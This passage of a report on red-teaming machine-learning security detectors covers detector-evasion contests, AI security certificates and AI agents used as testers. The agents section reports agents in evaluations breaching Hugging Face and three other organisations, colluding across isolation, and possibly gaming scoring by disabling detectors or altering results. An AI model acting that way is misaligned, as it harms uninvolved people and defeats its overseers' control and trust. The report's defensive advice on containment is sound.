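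The team did better after studying which parts of a Windows program it could change safely. It also noticed that EMBER compresses information about a program's sections into a fixed set of numbers, so adding a carefully chosen section could cancel out the effect of an existing one. Finding this required knowledge of both the model and the file format.

The phishing team attributed its success to phishing expertise and "pure chance". Its members had seen real phishing pages hidden in Morse code, which gave them ideas for disguising their own. Kaspersky concluded that simple changes requiring no knowledge of a model's design worked better than the sophisticated techniques.

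This suggests that knowing the material is at least as important as knowing the mathematics. The data scientists may still have needed their training, because they knew how to guess what a detector was measuring from a few probabilities, and a beginner might not have known how.

Apruzzese and colleagues make a similar case from the contest's records. Ryan Reeves, working alone, finished on day 12. Kaspersky's two data scientists used about half as many queries but finished on day 42, the last day. Counting every calendar day for each person, Kaspersky's team took 84 person-days, seven times Reeves's 12 (the paper says eight times).

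Nobody recorded the hours worked, so the real difference could be much smaller. Kaspersky made its first submission on day 31, and it had an incentive to wait because the public leaderboard showed how few queries it needed to win. Apruzzese and colleagues think the top two teams would probably have used more queries if Reeves had not set a target for them.

One recommendation is that a threat model should assume an attacker who is an expert in the general subject, such as web pages or Windows programs, but who may know nothing about the particular detector. A company that wants to imitate such an attacker needs testers with the same expertise.

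The statement in CUJO AI's announcement is therefore fair but incomplete. A curious person with a good tool can begin to find evasions without much mathematics. But the tester in the laptop example also had to choose a sample size, calculate an interval and decide whether a retrained detector had really improved, and no attack tool makes those decisions. Pearce, writing as moohax in *ML Resources For Offsec*, calls the learning curve "reasonably steep", and his reading list for security professionals includes textbooks on linear algebra and optimisation.

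### What current courses and certificates cover

Several training companies now offer certificates in testing AI systems. OffSec (2026) lists 11 modules and a starting price of $1,749 for AI-300, its course for the OffSec AI Red Teamer (OSAI) certificate. SANS's *SEC536* prepares students for the AI Penetration Tester (GAIPT) certificate from GIAC, SANS's certification body. GIAC uses an exam format in which candidates work on virtual machines.

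EC-Council, another certification body, offers one called COASP. The details in the table come from Securium Academy's *COASP vs OSAI+ (AI-300) The Complete 2026 Guide to AI Security Certifications*. Securium Academy sells such training, so the details are worth checking with EC-Council before buying.

The last two rows list courses in building detectors rather than attacking them. SANS's *SEC595* leads to GIAC's Machine Learning Engineer certificate (GMLE), which covers statistics and probability as well as machine learning, according to SANS's *SEC595 Brochure*. The other is Infosec Institute's *Cybersecurity Data Science Learning Path*.

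| Course or certificate | Main subjects | Length and exam |
|---|---|---|
| OffSec AI-300 (OSAI) | language models, agents, document retrieval, supply chain, infrastructure | 50 to 100 hours; 24-hour practical exam |
| SANS SEC536 (GAIPT) | language models and agents, with some computer vision and model theft | 3 days, 15 labs; hands-on exam |
| EC-Council COASP | attack and defence for AI systems | 5 days; 65 multiple-choice questions and 5 practical tasks |
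| SANS SEC595 (GMLE) | data science, statistics, machine learning | 6 days, 30 labs |
| Infosec Institute path | malware detectors, spam filters, fraud classifiers | short courses, some under an hour |

The two attack courses with a published syllabus, OffSec's AI-300 and SANS's SEC536, deal mainly with language models and with agents, which are language models that can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. The AI-300 syllabus doesn't name malware, phishing or fraud detectors. SEC536 comes closer to covering protective models, since its students practise evading a computer vision system and stealing a model, and learn to identify and get past the filters around a language model. Either course looks relevant to someone who tests those filters. SEC536 might help someone who tests an antivirus engine with general ideas, but neither syllabus includes altering malware while keeping it working.

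The emphasis on language models is understandable, because companies are adding them to their products and want someone to test them. But an "AI red teamer" certificate is weak evidence that the holder can test a malware detector.

SEC595 covers much of what the attack courses leave out, including the statistics. It would suit an experienced malware analyst who already knows the file formats. The Infosec Institute path is the closest match by subject, and it teaches students to keep false positives within a limit. But its course on malware detection lasts 43 minutes, and the one that introduces intrusion detection, spam filters and fraud classifiers lasts 11 minutes. By comparison, Schroeder worked for two years before he was ready to publish his models.

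Some certificates have similar names but serve other purposes. GIAC's Offensive AI Analyst (GOAA) covers using AI to carry out attacks. Its exam has 56 questions, lasts two hours and requires a score of 67%. CompTIA's SecAI+ seems to be more general. The part of its objectives reproduced in Knowt's *CompTIA SecAI+ Certification Exam Objectives*, an unofficial copy, covers types of AI, model training and validation, and prompt writing. These topics are useful background for a tester but don't provide practice in carrying out attacks.

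SANS considers a background in machine learning "helpful but not required" for SEC536, and asks only for familiarity with web interfaces and general security. This fits the view that people can start without much mathematics, but it also means an employer can't assume a GAIPT holder knows how to train a surrogate model or calculate a confidence interval.

### Does a certificate predict good work?

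OffSec (2026) calls its OSAI certificate "the definitive antidote to superficial understanding". SANS says its course puts people in a small group who can confidently assess AI systems. These are sales claims, and neither company's page gives figures on how certificate holders perform in real tests. GIAC says it uses a psychometric study to set pass marks, which should help make the standard consistent but does not show how well certificate holders perform at work.

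A practical exam probably tests skill better than multiple-choice questions, since the candidate has to make an attack work. But 24 hours is short compared with the weeks the best contestants spent on their attacks. Schroeder's first approach to the black-box problem failed, and he had to rethink it twice. A one-day exam can't easily test whether a candidate would keep rethinking an attack after it fails.

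Researchers could get better evidence about certification by giving certified and uncertified testers the same detectors and the same amount of time. The testers would need similar experience, because those who take an advanced exam may already be better than average. The score should account for valid bypasses and for mistakes, such as counting broken files as successes or reporting a faulty attack as proof that a detector is secure.

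Until such evidence exists for a certificate, an employer hiring someone to test a protective model can learn more from one of the candidate's previous reports, with confidential details removed, than from the certificate. The report would show whether the candidate measured a baseline, checked that altered files still worked and stated how many attempts failed. A small trial on an open model such as EMBER would show the same things.

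### AI agents as testers

Schroeder's search program could only choose from edits he had written. An AI agent can also write new ones, run them, read the error messages and decide what to try next. This could automate some of the work that people still had to do with earlier tools, such as guessing why a group of files failed.

Companies that sell penetration tests already use such agents. In 2026 CREST, a body that accredits security testing companies, introduced an accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing. It covers the use of AI to carry out tests and does not show that a company knows how to test a protective model, so a buyer who needs that skill has to ask about it separately.

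Agents also make it harder to keep a test within its agreed limits. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

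The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

A tester who uses an agent against an antivirus engine faces the same problem, though neither company was testing one. An agent that goes beyond the written authorisation could harm people who never agreed to the test. Telling the agent to stay within the authorisation is not enough, for the same reason that a system instruction is not enough to protect sensitive data. Something the agent can't change has to enforce the limits.

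For the laptop test, the tester could run the agent on a separate network that allows connections only to the test laptop and the scoring service. The agent would have no real passwords or company accounts, and no way to publish software or upload samples elsewhere. Before the test, the tester should try to reach an outside address from inside this network and confirm that the attempt fails. During the test, a separate system should record every connection, and someone should be available to shut everything down.

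If the detector needs the vendor's cloud service, the network can't be completely closed. The tester has to allow that one connection and agree with the vendor on how many requests the agent may send. A fast agent could overload the service or use up the agreed number of requests in minutes.

The tester also needs to protect the scoring. An agent that gets credit whenever the detector calls a file harmless might produce a file that no longer works, switch the detector off or change the recorded result. The tester should keep the validity check on a machine that the agent can't reach and stop the test if the agent tries to interfere with the check. Switching the detector off may reveal a weakness in the laptop's security, but it doesn't count as evading the model.

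### Do people remain necessary?

OffSec says automation can repeat a process but can't replicate a human operator's perspective. In the announcement of OSAI, OffSec's chief executive, Ning Wang, uses the term "Human Differential" for the judgement people need to find flaws in a system's logic. The company has an interest in this view because it sells training to people.

Some independent evidence suggests that human insight still adds to what automated testing can find. In the public contest on language models, people found attacks that an automated search had missed, and Ceschin and Botacin beat PEberus by working out why it had blocked some of their files. Schroeder's decisive change of approach came from a conversation with a colleague rather than from running his algorithms for longer.

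The opposing view is that these examples show what earlier tools couldn't do, and that the search program in the language model contest had only one run against a crowd of contestants. Schroeder's search took half an hour once he had set it up. The fourth-placed phishing contestant in 2021 used nearly 10,000 queries, but Apruzzese and colleagues think the work was automated and took little human effort. Where queries are free, even an inefficient program can cost less than an expert.

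The Hugging Face incident also makes it hard to argue that agents lack the technical ability to attack a real company. The problem was that they attacked one that was not supposed to be a target.

For now, it seems sensible to automate the repetitive parts of a test, such as trying known alterations on thousands of files or repeating old attacks after an update. This should give testers more time to investigate unusual failures and study the system around the model. Automation will also produce more apparent bypasses, and testers may have to spend some of the time they save checking whether the bypasses are real.

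Some tasks stay with people for reasons other than technical skill. The system's owner has to authorise the test, decide how much risk is acceptable and take responsibility if something goes wrong. An AI agent could draft the threat model, but the company still has to decide whether to accept 10% of altered malware getting past its detector.

It is less clear how new testers will learn. Schroeder found the mislabelled files in his data by reading about 10,000 scripts. An agent could now do much of this work for a beginner, but someone who has never sorted such data by hand may find it harder to notice when the agent mislabels it.
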